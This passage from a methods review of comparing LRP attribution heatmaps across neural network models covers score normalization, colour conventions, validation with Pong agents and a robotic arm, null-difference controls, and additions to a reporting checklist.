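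Dividing by some measure of the heatmap's size removes this effect, but the choice of measure can change the comparison. In models A and B, the LRP-0 scores of the object are 2 and 1.5:

| Scores divided by | Object, model A | Object, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1.5 |
| Output | 1 | 0.75 |
| Largest absolute score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Root mean square of the scores | 0.58 | 1.34 |
| Sum of absolute scores | 0.2 | 0.75 |

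Before scaling, the object has a higher score in A than in B. Dividing each model's scores by the largest absolute score shows the object at full colour in B but only half intensity in A, because A's background scores are so large. Pahde and colleagues divide by the root mean square to keep their measures numerically stable, but in a visual comparison of these two models, this would also make the object look weaker in A. Dividing by each model's output keeps the object's score higher in A and expresses each score as a share of that model's output, but it fails if the output is close to zero.

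Before averaging heatmaps from different methods, Tětková and colleagues transform the scores in each one to follow the same normal distribution, which preserves the ranking of the pixels. Applying this transformation to heatmaps from two models would remove any difference in how concentrated their relevance is, because both heatmaps would have the same proportion of high scores.

Colour conventions also differ between papers. Red usually marks positive relevance in LRP heatmaps, but Tětková and colleagues use red for negative and green for positive values. A reader who compares figures from two papers without checking the legends could mistake evidence against a class for evidence in its favour.

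### Models with a known difference

Researchers can test a comparison protocol on models that differ in a known way. Beylier and colleagues trained agents on versions of Pong that look alike but reward different behaviour. In one version, a second ball moves across the screen but earns nothing. In another, the agent also earns points when the second ball bounces off its paddle. If LRP profiles reflect what agents rely on, they should differ between these two groups of agents.

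The two groups, with 50 agents per version, were almost completely separate, with a test statistic of 0.97. Agents in the first group gave most relevance to the ball that earned points, while those in the second group shifted towards the second ball. Twenty agents from each version then faced 100 situations in which they could reach only one of the balls. They most often chose the ball that had received more relevance, and swapping the balls' colours did not change this preference.

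LRP still assigned some relevance to the worthless ball for agents in the first group, and these agents sometimes went after it. Without the behavioural test, a reader might have dismissed this relevance as an error of LRP, since the agents had not been rewarded for following that ball. Knowing how two models were trained is therefore not enough to know what they rely on.

A second comparison involved a simulated arm that had to press buttons. The buttons received more relevance in agents trained with moving buttons than in agents trained with fixed ones, which could rely on the arm's position instead. Moving buttons also made the task much harder, and the agents trained with them scored far lower (−4.5 against 76.4). The difference in relevance could therefore partly reflect how well the agents had learned the task.

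The network with a separate head for each photograph is a stricter control, because its structure determines which pixels cannot affect a given score. Rao and colleagues placed photographs of the same class in two opposite corners of the grid and explained the score for one corner. A method that marks class features wherever they appear would highlight both corners, as Grad-CAM did when applied at the last convolutional layer. LRP localized almost perfectly in the unmodified network but failed in the network with the cancelling neurons.

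It is just as important to check that a protocol finds no difference where none exists. A researcher can rescale a network's layers or merge its batch normalization into adjacent layers, confirm that the outputs are unchanged, and use the protocol to compare the two versions. Any difference it finds comes from LRP. If that difference is as large as the one between the two models of interest, the protocol cannot support a conclusion about them. Several training runs with different random seeds provide another baseline, since networks with equal accuracy can learn to use different features.

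### What to report

Sarpong and Commey offer a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution heatmaps, as a proposal and not an agreed standard. Under it, authors should report the model and the exact output explained, the definition of a feature, the reference values, how the method treats missing features, and the path or sampling design. They should also report which mathematical properties the method satisfies, how much random variation there is, the results of a randomization test, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the method's known weaknesses in that setting. The definition of a feature should include whether they used signed or absolute scores and whether they normalized, clipped, smoothed or recoloured the heatmap, which would cover most of the display choices above.

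The checklist has a gap for LRP. Sarpong and Commey count the conservation rule among the five choices that define an attribution method, yet none of the ten items asks for propagation rules or their parameters. An author could complete the whole list without revealing whether gamma was 0.04 or 0.25. For a comparison of models, the report would need at least these additions:

| Detail | Why it affects the comparison |
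|---|---|
| Rule and parameters for every layer, in each model | The same preset can assign different rules to different architectures |
| Whether epsilon is absolute or relative to the input sums | An absolute epsilon depends on the scale of the weights |
| Treatment of biases, batch normalization, skip connections and gates | Networks that compute the same function can receive different heatmaps |
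| Signed, positive or absolute sums for regions | Models A and B can change places |
| Settings tested, and where the conclusion changes | Readers can see whether the difference depends on the setting |

Sarpong and Commey also describe how to investigate why two attribution methods disagree. The researcher first checks that both explain the same output with the same features, then compares their reference values and their treatment of missing features, and then measures any approximation error. The researcher should report a substantive disagreement only if all of these match. The same order works for comparing two models. If one heatmap explains a logit and the other a probability, or if only one network has merged batch normalization, the researcher should remove that difference and repeat the comparison before attributing any disagreement to the models.
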